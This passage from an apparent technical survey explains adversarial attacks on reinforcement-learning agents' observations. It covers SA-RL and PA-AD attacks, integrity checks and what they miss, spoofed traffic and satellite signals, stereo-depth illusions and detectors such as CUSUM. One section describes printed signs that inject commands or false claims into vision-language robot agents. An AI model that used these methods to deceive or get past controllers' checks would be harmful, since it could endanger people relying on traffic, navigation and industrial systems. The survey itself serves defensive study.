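
### Where one-step attacks fall short

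An attack that pushes the agent away from its preferred action at every step can protect it. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a grid in which the agent must move right from a particular cell to reach either a reward of +1 or a penalty of −1. An attack that makes "right" less likely in that cell keeps the agent from both. The strongest attacker lets the agent make that move and misleads it afterwards.

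An attacker who chooses when to attack could refrain from attacking at the exit. Qiaoben and colleagues therefore construct a second grid, in which the route to the penalty starts with an action that the agent would not choose itself and that the attack does not happen to produce. These grids prove that such cases exist, but do not show how common they are in real tasks.

Some attackers look ahead only partly. In the Robust Sarsa attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with the SA-MDP, the attacker first watches the victim act and learns to estimate the return that follows each possible action. The attacker then searches for a false observation that makes the victim choose an action with a low estimated return. But the estimates come from unattacked behaviour, so they predict the return if the agent receives true observations from the next step onwards. In the tank, this attacker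 would consider one extra spell of pumping harmless, because it would expect the agent to correct it ten seconds later. It would see a chance to do harm only when the water was already at the limit.

### Training an attacker: SA-RL

Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires a list of all states and their transition probabilities. For robots and video games, no such list is practical, so the 2021 paper trains a neural network as the attacker. Later work calls this method SA-RL. One step of training goes like this:

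1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and proposes a change $\Delta$ to it.
2. The program trims $s + \Delta$ so that it stays within the budget.
3. The victim receives the trimmed observation and acts.
4. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state. The attacker records $-r$ as its own reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, a standard learning algorithm (PPO in these experiments) adjusts the attacker's network. The victim's network stays as it was.

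The attacker must be able to run the victim many times and see the true states and rewards, but it doesn't need the victim's parameters or gradients. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their method because a trained network only approximates the best attack.

The tests used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Under Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, the four-legged Ant mostly stopped moving and scored 268, compared with 5,687 without an attack. Under SA-RL it scored −872, because it moved in the opposite direction to its goal. The difference between the attacks was smaller for a two-legged robot called Walker, which scored 1,336 under Robust Sarsa and 1,086 under SA-RL. Planning further ahead evidently helps the attacker more in some tasks than in others.

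The same tests included Snooping, a black-box method by Inkawhich and colleagues for attackers with limited access to data, and its effect varied widely between agents. It reduced the score of HalfCheetah, a running robot, from 7,117 to 1,637. On the one-legged Hopper, however, it did slightly less damage than random noise, leaving a score of 2,234 compared with 2,101.

### Splitting the work: PA-AD

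SA-RL has to learn a change to every number in the observation. That is manageable for Hopper, which observes 11 numbers, but the Atari agents of Huang and colleagues observed 28,224. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem by using the fact that the game responds only to the agent's actions. Two false screens that lead to the same action probabilities have the same effect on what happens next, so the attacker can first plan the agent's behaviour and then work out the pixels that produce it.

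Their method, PA-AD, has two parts. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. An *actor*, which does not learn, then searches within the budget for a false observation that causes this change. For the Pong policy that gives 73% to "up" and 27% to "down", the director might choose to shift probability from "up" to "down". The actor would then use the policy's gradients to search for the permitted screen that shifts the most probability.

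In general, the director's choice is a list $d$ with one number per action. The numbers add up to zero, since any probability taken from one action has to go to another. The actor solves

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat{s}) - \pi(s)\| \quad \text{with } \pi(\hat{s}) - \pi(s) \text{ pointing in the direction } d.$$

The attacker loses nothing by pushing as far as possible, because Sun and colleagues prove that at least one worst-case change in behaviour lies at the edge of what the budget allows. The director therefore only has to learn which direction to push, not how far. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director picks an action and the actor tries to make the victim rate it highest. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces, the director picks a target action and the actor brings the victim's action as close to the target as it can.

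A typical Atari game has no more than 18 actions, so the director learns to choose among a few options instead of designing an image. The two-stage attack by Qiaoben and colleagues also steers the victim toward particular behaviour, but it gets its target by training a separate policy to score badly. PA-AD's director learns from how the victim responds to the actor's false observations, so it can learn which targets are achievable within the budget.

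PA-AD needs access to the victim's parameters, whereas SA-RL can work without them. Sun and colleagues compared the two on ordinary PPO agents for four robots, with scores averaged over 50 episodes. The budget limits how much each input number can change after the inputs are normalised to a common scale. The one-step attack, by Zhang and colleagues, makes the victim's next action differ as much as possible from its normal one.

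| Robot | Numbers observed | Budget | No attack | Random noise | One-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

For all four robots, the two trained attackers did far more damage than the one-step attack with the same budget. Someone who tested the Ant agent only with random noise would have seen a loss of 7% and might have called it robust.

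PA-AD was the stronger of the two except on HalfCheetah. In theory they should be equally strong, because the best solution to each one's learning problem is a strongest possible attack, but a real training run may not reach that solution. PA-AD's largest lead was on Ant, where SA-RL had to learn changes to 111 numbers.

On Atari games, where the observations are much larger, SA-RL barely worked. Sun and colleagues gave both attackers the same number of training steps against DQN agents. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, SA-RL lowered the victim's score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21, the minimum. In Road Runner, with a budget of 0.0005, SA-RL lowered the score from 46,278 to 43,615, while PA-AD lowered it to 0. SA-RL might have done better with more training.

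PA-AD's advantage was sometimes small. In Seaquest, it reduced a DQN agent's score to 2,304, while an improved one-step attack by Korkmaz reduced it to 2,337. Rounding to an ordinary image format would erase a change of 0.0002, as it would the smallest changes in Huang and colleagues' tests.

### Spending the budget on the inputs that matter

PA-AD plans which behaviour to cause, but an attacker can also plan which parts of an observation to change. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference this makes with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. When the attacker spread the false changes evenly over all inputs, the robot strayed a little but still reached the goal. When the attacker applied the same budget mainly to the inputs that describe what lies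 ahead, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

How much an attacker gains by leaving unimportant inputs alone depends on how one measures the budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, changing four inputs by 0.05 each uses as much of it as changing one input by 0.1, so skipping unimportant inputs allows larger changes to the important ones. If the budget limits the largest change to any input, skipping one doesn't allow larger changes to the others, although a sparser change may be harder to notice.

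Their attack, called STAR, learns a soft mask, a set of weights that shrinks the changes to inputs with little influence on the outcome. The second part of its objective rewards high mutual information between the false changes, the true states and the victim's actions, in order to drive the victim into a wider variety of states, including ones it handles badly. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Zhang and colleagues argue that making the victim's actions as unusual as possible is not enough, because an agent can often take a different action and still earn about the same return. They report that STAR did more damage than the attacks they compared it with. Like PA-AD, STAR is a white-box attack, so its results show what an attacker with full knowledge of the policy could do.

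### One planning problem for every channel

A real intruder may be able to alter commands or equipment as well as observations. McMahan and colleagues show that the best combination of such attacks is still the solution to a single Markov decision process. In this process, each of the four exchanges between agent and environment is a separate step. The attacker can replace the true state $s$ (for example by draining some of the tank), then the observation $o$, then the command $a$ and finally the reward $r$.

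At each point, the attacker needs to remember only what has happened since the step began: $s$, then $(s,o)$, then $(s,o,a)$, then $(s,o,a,r)$. These records are the states of the attacker's problem, and the permitted replacements are its actions. If the attacker can reach only the observations, the true value is the only option at the other three points. The attacker collects its own reward only at the fourth point, so each small step uses a discount factor of $\gamma^{1/4}$ to give a total discount of $\gamma$ over four steps.

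If the rewards take a finite number of values, the size of this problem is at most a fixed power of the original problem's size. Ordinary planning methods then find the best attack in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A tank with 200 possible levels, 200 possible readings, two actions and two rewards gives at most 160,000 combinations at the fourth point, which a computer handles easily. The result is less useful for a screen of pixels, because the number of possible screens is already astronomical.

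The four-way division also preserves linear structure in the attacker's problem when both the policy and the environment have it. Each small step in McMahan and colleagues' version involves only the policy or the environment, whereas every transition in Zhang and colleagues' version multiplies the policy's probabilities by the environment's. With the linear structure preserved, an attacker can use efficient methods for linear problems even when there are too many states to list.

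McMahan and colleagues tried the attacks on a ten-by-ten grid with lava in some cells. The agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the goal in the opposite corner. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Its best route gives a return of 3. The attacker can make any change, but only in two unmonitored areas near the other two corners.

False observations lowered the return to −100 by leading the agent into lava, and false commands lowered it to −160 by forcing the agent in. Changing the agent's true position lowered the return only to 0 because, the researchers explain, an agent moved into lava walks straight out again. In this grid, false observations did more harm than physically moving the agent because they kept the agent making wrong choices.

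Computing the best defence is harder than computing the best attack. The agent must commit to a policy first, knowing that the attacker will study it and respond. If the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is because the agent must act without knowing the true state, as in a POMDP. If the agent always sees the true state and the attacker is limited to the other channels, the best defence can be computed in polynomial time in the cases that McMahan and colleagues analyse.

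Knowing where attacks can happen helps an agent a great deal. When the agent on the lava grid knew which areas were unmonitored, it learned a new policy that took a route between them and kept the full return of 3 under the strongest attack. This worked because an equally short route happened to exist.

### Attackers who want something else

The planning method of McMahan and colleagues works unchanged for attackers with goals other than a low return, because the attacker's reward can be any function $g(s,a,r)$ of the state, the action and the agent's reward. They cite Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), who trained a network to compute false observations that serve such goals.

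One such objective is to make a system less safe without changing its reward. For example, an attacker with a budget of 39 centimetres can hold the water tank's level at about 1.59 metres, which leaves one centimetre below the limit instead of forty. The agent still earns 0 at every step, as it would without an attack, so anyone who watches only its return sees nothing wrong. But an unexpected inflow of 20 litres would now take the tank over the limit. The worst-case return can therefore show that an agent is vulnerable, but it can't rule out harms that the reward function doesn't count.

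An attacker may also face several agents but be able to falsify the observations of only some of them. McMahan and colleagues point out that the attacker can treat a team as one agent whose action is the combination of everyone's actions. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the team, and ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024. To model an attack on part of the team, one again permits only the true observation for the other agents.

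The harm such an attack can do depends on whether the rest of the team can compensate for it. Suppose two pumps with separate controllers supply the tank, each delivering one litre per second, while users draw one litre per second. If the attacker fools one controller into pumping all the time, the other stops its pump once the water is above 1.2 metres. Supply then equals demand, and the level stays constant. If each pump delivered two litres per second, the fooled controller alone could overflow the tank, even though the other controller received the true level and had switched its pump off.

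## What do integrity checks prove, and what do they leave open?

Most of the attacks described so far put a false observation straight into the policy, but a real controller would usually test a reading first. An *integrity check* tests a reading's format, range, origin or freshness, or whether anyone altered it on the way. Such checks stop many attacks, but none of them tests whether the reading is true.

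### Five claims about one reading

Suppose the water tank's controller receives the number 2048, which stands for 1.00 metres, along with the gauge's name, the time and a code made with the gauge's secret key. One could make five different claims about this reading:

- It is *well formed*: it is a whole number between 0 and 4095, in the expected place in the message.
- It is *authentic*: it came from the named gauge, and nobody has altered it since.
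- It is *fresh*: the gauge sent it just now, and the controller has not received it before.
- It is *plausible*: it fits what the controller expects, given the recent levels and what the pump has been doing.
- It is *true*: the water stands at 1.00 metres, give or take the gauge's normal error.

A reading can satisfy the first four claims and still be false. If someone holds the gauge's float at one metre while the water stands at 1.5 metres, the gauge correctly measures the float's height, signs the result and sends it on time. The reading also looks plausible if the float was already near one metre when the person grabbed it.

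A true reading can also fail the other tests. If the gauge's clock runs slow, the controller may reject a correct level as out of date. The controller then still has to decide whether to run the pump, but with less information.

### How the checks work

Format and range tests are the simplest integrity checks. If the message has room for 65,536 values and only 4,096 of them are valid, a range test catches 15 out of 16 random transmission errors. It doesn't catch an attacker who chooses a valid number. A tighter range, say 0.8 to 1.6 metres, would exclude more false readings, but it would also reject a true reading of 1.7 metres, when the controller most needs an accurate reading.

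To establish that a reading is authentic, engineers use cryptography. One method is a *message authentication code*:

1. The gauge and the controller share a secret key $k$.
2. The gauge puts the number, its name and the time into a message $m$, computes a code $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$, and sends both.
3. The controller computes $\mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$ from the message it received and compares the result with $t$.

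An intruder who changes 2539 to 2048 in transit needs a new code that matches 2048. If the code is 128 bits long, a blind guess has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of being right, or about one in $3 \times 10^{38}$.

A *digital signature* does the same job with two keys. The gauge signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature therefore indicates that the message came from the holder of that private key. If ten gauges instead share one key for their authentication codes, a valid code shows only that one of the ten, or the controller, produced the message.

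Both methods show only that someone or something with the key computed the code over exactly this message. To conclude that the gauge measured this level, we must also assume that the key never left the gauge and that the gauge's software signs what its sensor measured.

Neither method stops an intruder from recording a valid message and sending it again later. A timestamp inside the signed message limits this if the clocks agree. If the controller accepts messages up to 30 seconds old, an intruder can delay a reading by at most that long, during which the tank's level changes by three centimetres. Another option, which needs no clock, is a counter. The gauge numbers its messages, and the controller accepts only a higher number than the last one. This stops repeats, but an intruder can still hold back a message and deliver it late, as long as no later message has arrived first.

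The controller can also send the gauge a random number and require it in the signed reply, which shows that the gauge signed the message after the request. But all these methods only date the message, and the measurement in it may be older. For example, a gauge whose sensor froze an hour ago will send the hour-old level with a current timestamp.

These requirements have been familiar for decades. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) summarises Robert Jueneman's rules for computer networks, which include ways to verify that data are unchanged, trace data to an authorised originator, supply a trusted date and time, and apply programs to data in the right order. Checking whether readings are plausible requires a different test, which compares them with a physical or learned model of the plant.

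The table shows how the first three kinds of check deal with false readings that arise at different points between the water and the policy.

| How the reading becomes false | Format and range test | Authentication code or signature | Timestamp or counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone holds the gauge's float down | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone shifts the sensor's zero point | Stops it only if the result is out of range | Misses it | Misses it |
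| Altered software in the gauge changes the number before signing | Misses a number within range | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone with the gauge's key signs a false number | Misses a number within range | Misses it | Misses it if the message carries the right time or count |
| An intruder changes the number in transit | Misses a number within range | Stops it | Misses it |
| An intruder repeats an old message | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
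| An intruder delays a message | Misses it | Misses it | A timestamp limits the delay |
| Hostile code changes the number after the controller has verified it | Misses a number within range | Misses it | Misses it |

Cryptographic protection covers a message from the point where the gauge signs it to the point where the controller verifies it. Engineers can extend this protection by building the signing chip into the sensor and by verifying the message just before the policy uses it, but they cannot extend it to the water the gauge measures. Jueneman's rules describe a similar limit at the receiving end, where the human user has to take responsibility for what the final display shows if an uncertified program stands between it and a certified one.

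Authentication still reduces the number of people who can deceive the agent. If the water testbed had authenticated its messages, an attacker on its network would also have needed access to a sensor, a key or the controller. Attackers with such access can send false readings that pass every check in the table.

### Two true states, one set of data

The cases that the checks miss have a common cause. Let $D$ be everything that a check receives: the message, its code, the time, any stored readings, and data from other sensors if the check uses them. These data depend on the true state $s$ and on what the attacker does, $a$, so we can write $D = h(s,a)$. The check is a function $c$ that turns $D$ into "accept" or "reject". It follows that

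$$\text{if } h(s_1,a_1) = h(s_2,a_2), \quad\text{then}\quad c\big(h(s_1,a_1)\big) = c\big(h(s_2,a_2)\big).$$

In the tank, let $s_1$ be a level of 1.0 metres with nobody interfering, and let $s_2$ be a level of 1.5 metres with someone holding the float at 1.0 metres. In both cases the controller receives 2048 with the right time and a valid signature. A check that accepts this reading misses the attack in the second case, and one that rejects it raises a false alarm in the first.

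The argument holds however the check works, so a larger neural network, a longer key or a random decision doesn't help. If the check rejects these data with probability $r$, its false alarm rate is $r$ and its miss rate is $1-r$. The two always add up to 1, so the check does no better than one that ignores the data and rejects readings at random.

The policy has the same limit, because it also computes its output from the data it receives. It should run the pump at 1.0 metres and stop it at 1.5 metres, but it receives the number 2048 in both cases, so it will do the same thing in both.

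This doesn't mean that the controller should treat both cases as equally likely. If each would produce these data with certainty, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(s_1, a_1 \mid D)}{P(s_2, a_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(s_1, a_1)}{P(s_2, a_2)}.$$

Suppose an operator already believed that an undisturbed tank at 1.0 metres was a thousand times as likely as a tank at 1.5 metres with its float held. That ratio doesn't change when the reading passes the check. Accepting the reading may well be sensible, but the operator's confidence that nobody is holding the float comes from what they know about locks, guards and past attacks, not from the check.

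The argument applies only if *all* the data are the same. If the controller keeps earlier readings, holding the float still will soon reveal the attack, because the level of an undisturbed tank rises by one centimetre per step while the pump runs. The attacker then has to move the float to match that rise. In practice, gauges are noisy and the two streams of data may be similar rather than identical, so telling them apart becomes a statistical problem.

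To defeat the argument, the check needs evidence that the attacker cannot shape and that differs between the two states. Both conditions are necessary:

- A second float in a locked shaft meets both. It reads 1.0 metres in one case and 1.5 in the other, and the attacker can't reach it.
- A meter on the pump's power cable may be out of the attacker's reach, but if the pump draws the same current at both levels, the meter can't separate them.
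- A second electronic gauge attached to the same float adds nothing, because whoever holds the float controls both readings.

An independent sensor can therefore solve the problem, but only if it is independent of this attacker and sensitive to this difference.

### The warehouse count

Computer-security researchers met the same problem in business records. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, published in 1987 by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that security research had concentrated on keeping data secret and neglected the integrity controls that businesses needed. According to Ruthberg and Polk, Clark and Wilson defined integrity as internal consistency together with good correspondence to the real world. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* illustrates this with a stock list, which a company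 can check by counting the actual stock.

Suppose a warehouse starts the month with 500 valves, records a delivery of 120 and ships 80. The computer shows 540, and its checks confirm that the sum is right, that authorised staff made every entry and that nobody has changed the entries since. But the delivery contained only 100 valves, so the shelves hold 520. Counting the valves on the shelves would reveal the discrepancy, but examining the records can't, because a warehouse that really held 540 could have the same records.

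In a follow-up paper for the 1989 workshop, Clark and Wilson conclude that integrity controls can never be entirely inside the computer and must include cross-checks with external reality. Once someone has verified the data externally, the computer can be expected to preserve their integrity. The paper describes three links between a system and the world:

- a procedure that compares the data with external reality,
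- certification that each program correctly models the real process it stands for,
- separation of duties, so that people with different motives handle different parts of a task.

The third link matters for the count because if the clerk who invented 20 valves also counts the shelves, the count can be as false as the delivery record. The condition that an attacker must not be able to shape the evidence applies to the clerk too.

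An external check must catch a false reading before the attacker can do harm. That leaves less time when an agent controls a machine than when a warehouse counts its stock. Measuring a water tank with a stick every morning would reveal a false gauge, but a frozen reading can make the tank overflow within minutes.

### Traffic signals and a car that isn't there

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, showed how correctly signed but false messages could affect I-SIG, a traffic signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Cars broadcast their position and speed by radio, and I-SIG uses these messages to decide how long each light stays green. In earlier tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG cut total delay by 26.6%.

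The researchers assumed that the planned signature system for these messages would work perfectly. The attacker controls one car, perhaps parked at a petrol station beside the junction. The car uses its own identity and signs every message correctly, so its messages are well formed, authentic and fresh, but they report a false position and speed. I-SIG rejects any position outside the junction's map, so the attacker reports one inside it.

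The attacker can choose among eight streams of traffic and 131 arrival times, from 0 to 130 seconds ahead, which makes 1,048 options. Chen and colleagues tried all of them on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic. With I-SIG's standard settings, at least one option increased the total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by as much as 68.1%. That more than cancels the system's benefit, since

$$(1 - 0.266) \times (1 + 0.681) \approx 1.234,$$

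which is 23.4% more delay than without I-SIG.

A single false car can delay traffic at a junction that typically has over 100 cars, because I-SIG has only a few seconds to compute each plan. To save time, its standard settings give each stream of traffic only one green light per plan, and the planner tries to serve every car during that green. A false car reported as arriving very late keeps its stream's light green while real cars in the other streams wait. When the researchers allowed longer plans, the planner could leave the late car for a second green light, and this weakness became less common.

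I-SIG has a different weakness while many cars still have no radio, because it has to estimate how many of those cars are waiting. It takes the farthest stopped car that reports its position as the end of the queue and assumes one car for every 6.56 metres in front of it. A false report of a car standing 200 metres back in an empty lane would therefore add about 30 nonexistent cars to the estimate. In a simulation of a real junction using traffic measured there, the resulting jams blocked whole approaches. While the jams lasted, 22% of the cars took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

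These tests used a fixed planning algorithm, not a reinforcement-learning agent, and all the delays come from simulation. A learned signal controller that relied on the same messages could not tell the false car from a real one either, but the damage could be quite different because the weakness of the one-green plan is specific to this planner. An attacker who controlled several cars could also make their reports support one another, so checking a report against those of neighbouring cars would give a controller little protection.

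Chen and colleagues' recommendations include detecting false reports with sensors that the road operator controls. A camera or a detector in the road provides useful evidence if it covers the false car's reported position and the attacker cannot tamper with it.

### Satellite signals from the wrong place

Satellite navigation shows how authentic data can lead to a false position. A receiver measures when signals arrive from several satellites. If it is at position $x$ and satellite $i$ is at position $p_i$, the measured distance is

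$$\rho_i = \|x - p_i\| + c\,b,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for the three coordinates of its position and for $b$.

Now suppose that an attacker picks up the genuine signals at another place, $y$, and relays them to the receiver so that they drown out the direct ones. The relay delays all of them by the same time $\tau$. The receiver then measures

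$$\rho_i = \|y - p_i\| + c\,(b + \tau).$$

These are exactly the distances that an undisturbed receiver at $y$ would measure if its clock error were $b + \tau$, so the victim computes its position as $y$.

Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, offers a service that authenticates its navigation messages, which contain the satellites' orbits and clock corrections. This stops an attacker from forging messages, but relayed messages pass because they are genuine. The service does not authenticate a message's time of arrival, which the receiver needs to calculate its position. A receiver with a rough clock can reject a recording from an hour ago, but a live relay over three kilometres adds a delay of only about ten microseconds, which is too short for such a clock to detect.

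With its own precise clock, the receiver could detect the relay. If the clock is accurate to one microsecond, a sudden change of ten microseconds in $b$ reveals the relay. But the signal travels 300 metres in one microsecond, so a relay over a shorter distance that adds little delay of its own could still go undetected. The relay in this example deceives a navigation receiver, and a reinforcement-learning agent flying a drone would receive the false position as its observation.

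### Correct pictures, wrong distances

Stereo cameras can be deceived before any signing takes place. They estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. An object appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the shift $d$, in pixels, gives the distance

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the cameras. With $f = 700$ and $B = 0.12$ metres, an object 10 metres away has a shift of 8.4 pixels.

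To find the shift, the software has to match the pixels that show the same point in the two pictures. On a surface with regular stripes, several matches can look equally good. A match that is four pixels off makes the object seem 6.8 or 19.1 metres away, depending on the direction of the error.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found this weakness in conventional matching algorithms, in neural networks that estimate depth, and in a system that combined stereo pictures with laser measurements. In a real-world driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In a driving simulator, they showed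 that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 12 metres in about 1.1 seconds.

In the driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). Regular patterns such as those of fence bars can cause the same error without an attacker. These accounts don't describe any of the systems as reinforcement-learning agents, but if an agent received the estimated distance as an observation, that observation would contain the same error.

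In this attack, both pictures accurately show what was in front of the cameras, so signing them would change nothing. But the pictures also show that several matches fit about equally well, and the distance calculated from them does not show this. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence that uses the similarity scores of the possible matches to detect and suppress wrong distances. A check that received only the final number, say 6.8 metres, could not distinguish the illusion from a real object at that distance. Two states that are identical in the processed data may therefore differ in the raw data, and a check earlier in the processing can sometimes tell them apart.

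### False reports in a defended network

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) trained reinforcement-learning agents to protect a critical server in an emulated network of 100 computers and 172 links. The attack on the agents took place during training, rather than after it. An intruder spread from computer to computer, and at each step the agent could isolate a computer, reconnect one, move the server or do nothing. Its observation had one bit for each computer (compromised or not) and one for each link (up or down), 272 bits in all. Every combination of bits was well formed, so a format test could not reject any false observation.

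The attacker falsified at most four reports per step, making up to two compromised computers appear clean and up to two clean ones appear compromised. It didn't know the agents' neural networks, so it trained a substitute agent on the part of the computer network it could see, and chose the false reports that made the best action look least attractive.

Without the attack, the best policy in the larger of two set-ups kept the server safe and 82 of the 100 computers connected. Under the strongest attack, the server was compromised in almost all runs. A few well-chosen errors evidently did more harm than a larger number of random ones. The monitoring system randomly missed 10% of compromised computers in these experiments, and the researchers report that even a 25% miss rate had no obvious effect.

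A signature on each report would not prove that the report is true, because an intruder who controls a computer may also control its key and can sign a false report that the computer is clean. Han and colleagues tried a defence that needs no keys. It assumes that the attacker chose which reports to falsify so as to lower the estimated value of the agent's preferred action. For each observation, it therefore flips the reports that, once flipped, raise that value most. With this defence, the attacker compromised the server less often, in under 30% of runs on average, even when the defender guessed the number of false reports wrongly. When there was no attack, the defence usually did little harm.

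This defence is consistent with the argument from identical data, even though it uses no outside evidence, because it does not establish which computers are compromised. It assumes that the attacker chooses in a particular way, and the tests used an attacker who did. A different attacker could produce the same reports for other reasons, and the defence would then "correct" them in the same way.

### Signs, pages and tool results

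Agents built on language models, or on vision-language models that also take images, receive web pages, tool results and road signs as observations, and a genuine page from the right website can still contain a false statement. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with readable text in view of robots that used GPT-4o or InternVL. These are general vision-language models, not policies trained by reinforcement learning for the robots' tasks. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's intended answer 71% of the time when choosing a roof for a drone to land on, 82% when driving a car and 91% when searching for a police car from the air. InternVL did so 51% to 67% of the time, compared with 15% to 33% without a sign. Printed signs also worked at least 87% of the time on a real robotic vehicle. Among the examples in The Decoder's *A printed sign can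 hijack a self-driving car*, "Safe to land" on a crowded roof and "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car are false statements, while "Turn left" is an injected command. A system that never followed commands in its surroundings would resist "Turn left", although a self-driving car has to obey real road signs. The false police marking could still fool such a system, because reading such markings is part of the search task.

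## How well do detectors recognise false observations?

A frozen gauge on the water tank can pass every check of format, signature and freshness, but its readings soon stop matching what the pump is doing. A *detector* checks for mismatches like this, which may indicate an attack. It usually predicts the next observation from past observations and actions, and raises an alarm when the reported observation differs too much from the prediction.

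### Residuals and the CUSUM rule

The difference between an observation $o_t$ and its prediction $\hat{o}_t$ is the *residual*:

$$r_t = o_t - \hat{o}_t.$$

The tank's detector can predict each level by adding a centimetre to the last reported level if the pump ran, or subtracting a centimetre if it didn't. If the gauge freezes while the pump runs, the residual is −1 centimetre at every step.

Working gauges make errors too. Suppose that ordinary errors sometimes produce a residual of 0.9 centimetres. If the detector tested each reading separately, a limit of 0.8 would cause false alarms, and a limit of 1.1 would never catch the frozen gauge. The *CUSUM* rule (short for cumulative sum) gets around this by keeping a running sum of surprise:

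$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b).$$

The allowance $b$ is the largest residual that the detector tolerates. The sum $S_t$ grows while residuals are larger than $b$ and shrinks towards zero while they are smaller. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In the following run, $b$ is 0.6 centimetres. The gauge works normally for five steps and then freezes while the pump keeps running.

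| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | works | works | works | works | works | frozen | frozen | frozen | frozen | frozen |
| Size of residual (cm) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Running sum (cm) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the detector raises a false alarm at step 4. A threshold of 1.0 avoids that false alarm, and the detector catches the freeze at step 8, on the third frozen reading. A threshold of 2.0 would tolerate more noise but delay the alarm by two steps.

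The false alarm rate an operator can accept depends on how often the detector runs. The tank's controller takes 8,640 readings a day, so a rate of 1% per reading would mean about 86 false alarms a day.

### Comparing actions instead of pixels

For an agent that plays from screen images, the residual in pixels is of little use. The change that fools a policy can be smaller than the ordinary error of any program that predicts the next frame. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, therefore compare actions. Three of them had also worked on the enchanting attack. Their detector works like this at each step:

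1. A separate network predicts the current frame from the previous frames and the actions the agent took.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once for the observed frame and once for the predicted one.
3. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and reports an attack if the total exceeds a threshold.
4. If it reports an attack, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

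Suppose a Pong policy gives "up" a probability of 73% for the predicted frame and 40% for the observed one. The differences, 0.33 for "up" and 0.33 for "down", add up to 0.66, even if no pixel differs visibly. The method relies on the attack fooling the policy but not the frame predictor. Once an attack has gone on for a few steps, however, the predictor also receives altered frames.

The researchers trained a frame predictor on a million frames for each of five Atari games and attacked deep Q-networks at half of all time steps. They used FGSM and two stronger methods, changing each pixel by at most 0.003. Their detector generally outperformed three detectors designed for single images, and it still worked when an attack lasted 200 frames. Agents that switched to the predicted frames kept most of their performance even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames.

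In these tests, the attacker knew the policy's parameters but did not know about the detector. The method also needs accurate predictions. In Pong, less accurate frame predictors made worse detectors, and Lin and colleagues expect difficulties outside controlled settings, where the next image is much harder to predict than in a video game.

### Has the world changed, or only the report?

Simulated robots observe positions and speeds, which are easier to predict than images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues train five neural networks on transitions from normal operation. Each network predicts a range of possible next states, to allow for randomness in the environment. The networks' predictions also tend to differ where training data was scarce. The detector draws 200 possible next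 states from each network, measures how far each of the 1,000 is from the actual next state, and combines the distances into one score. It sets its alarm threshold using normal data held out from training.

The main tests disturbed the simulated world itself, for example by pushing a robot arm with an unexpected force, and involved no attacker. The researchers were looking for *out-of-distribution* situations, meaning ones unlike those in training. They report that their method detected these disturbances better than the methods they compared it with. An earlier detector, from Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), also monitors prediction errors, using a network with a memory. According to Haider and colleagues, its tests only added noise to the observations.

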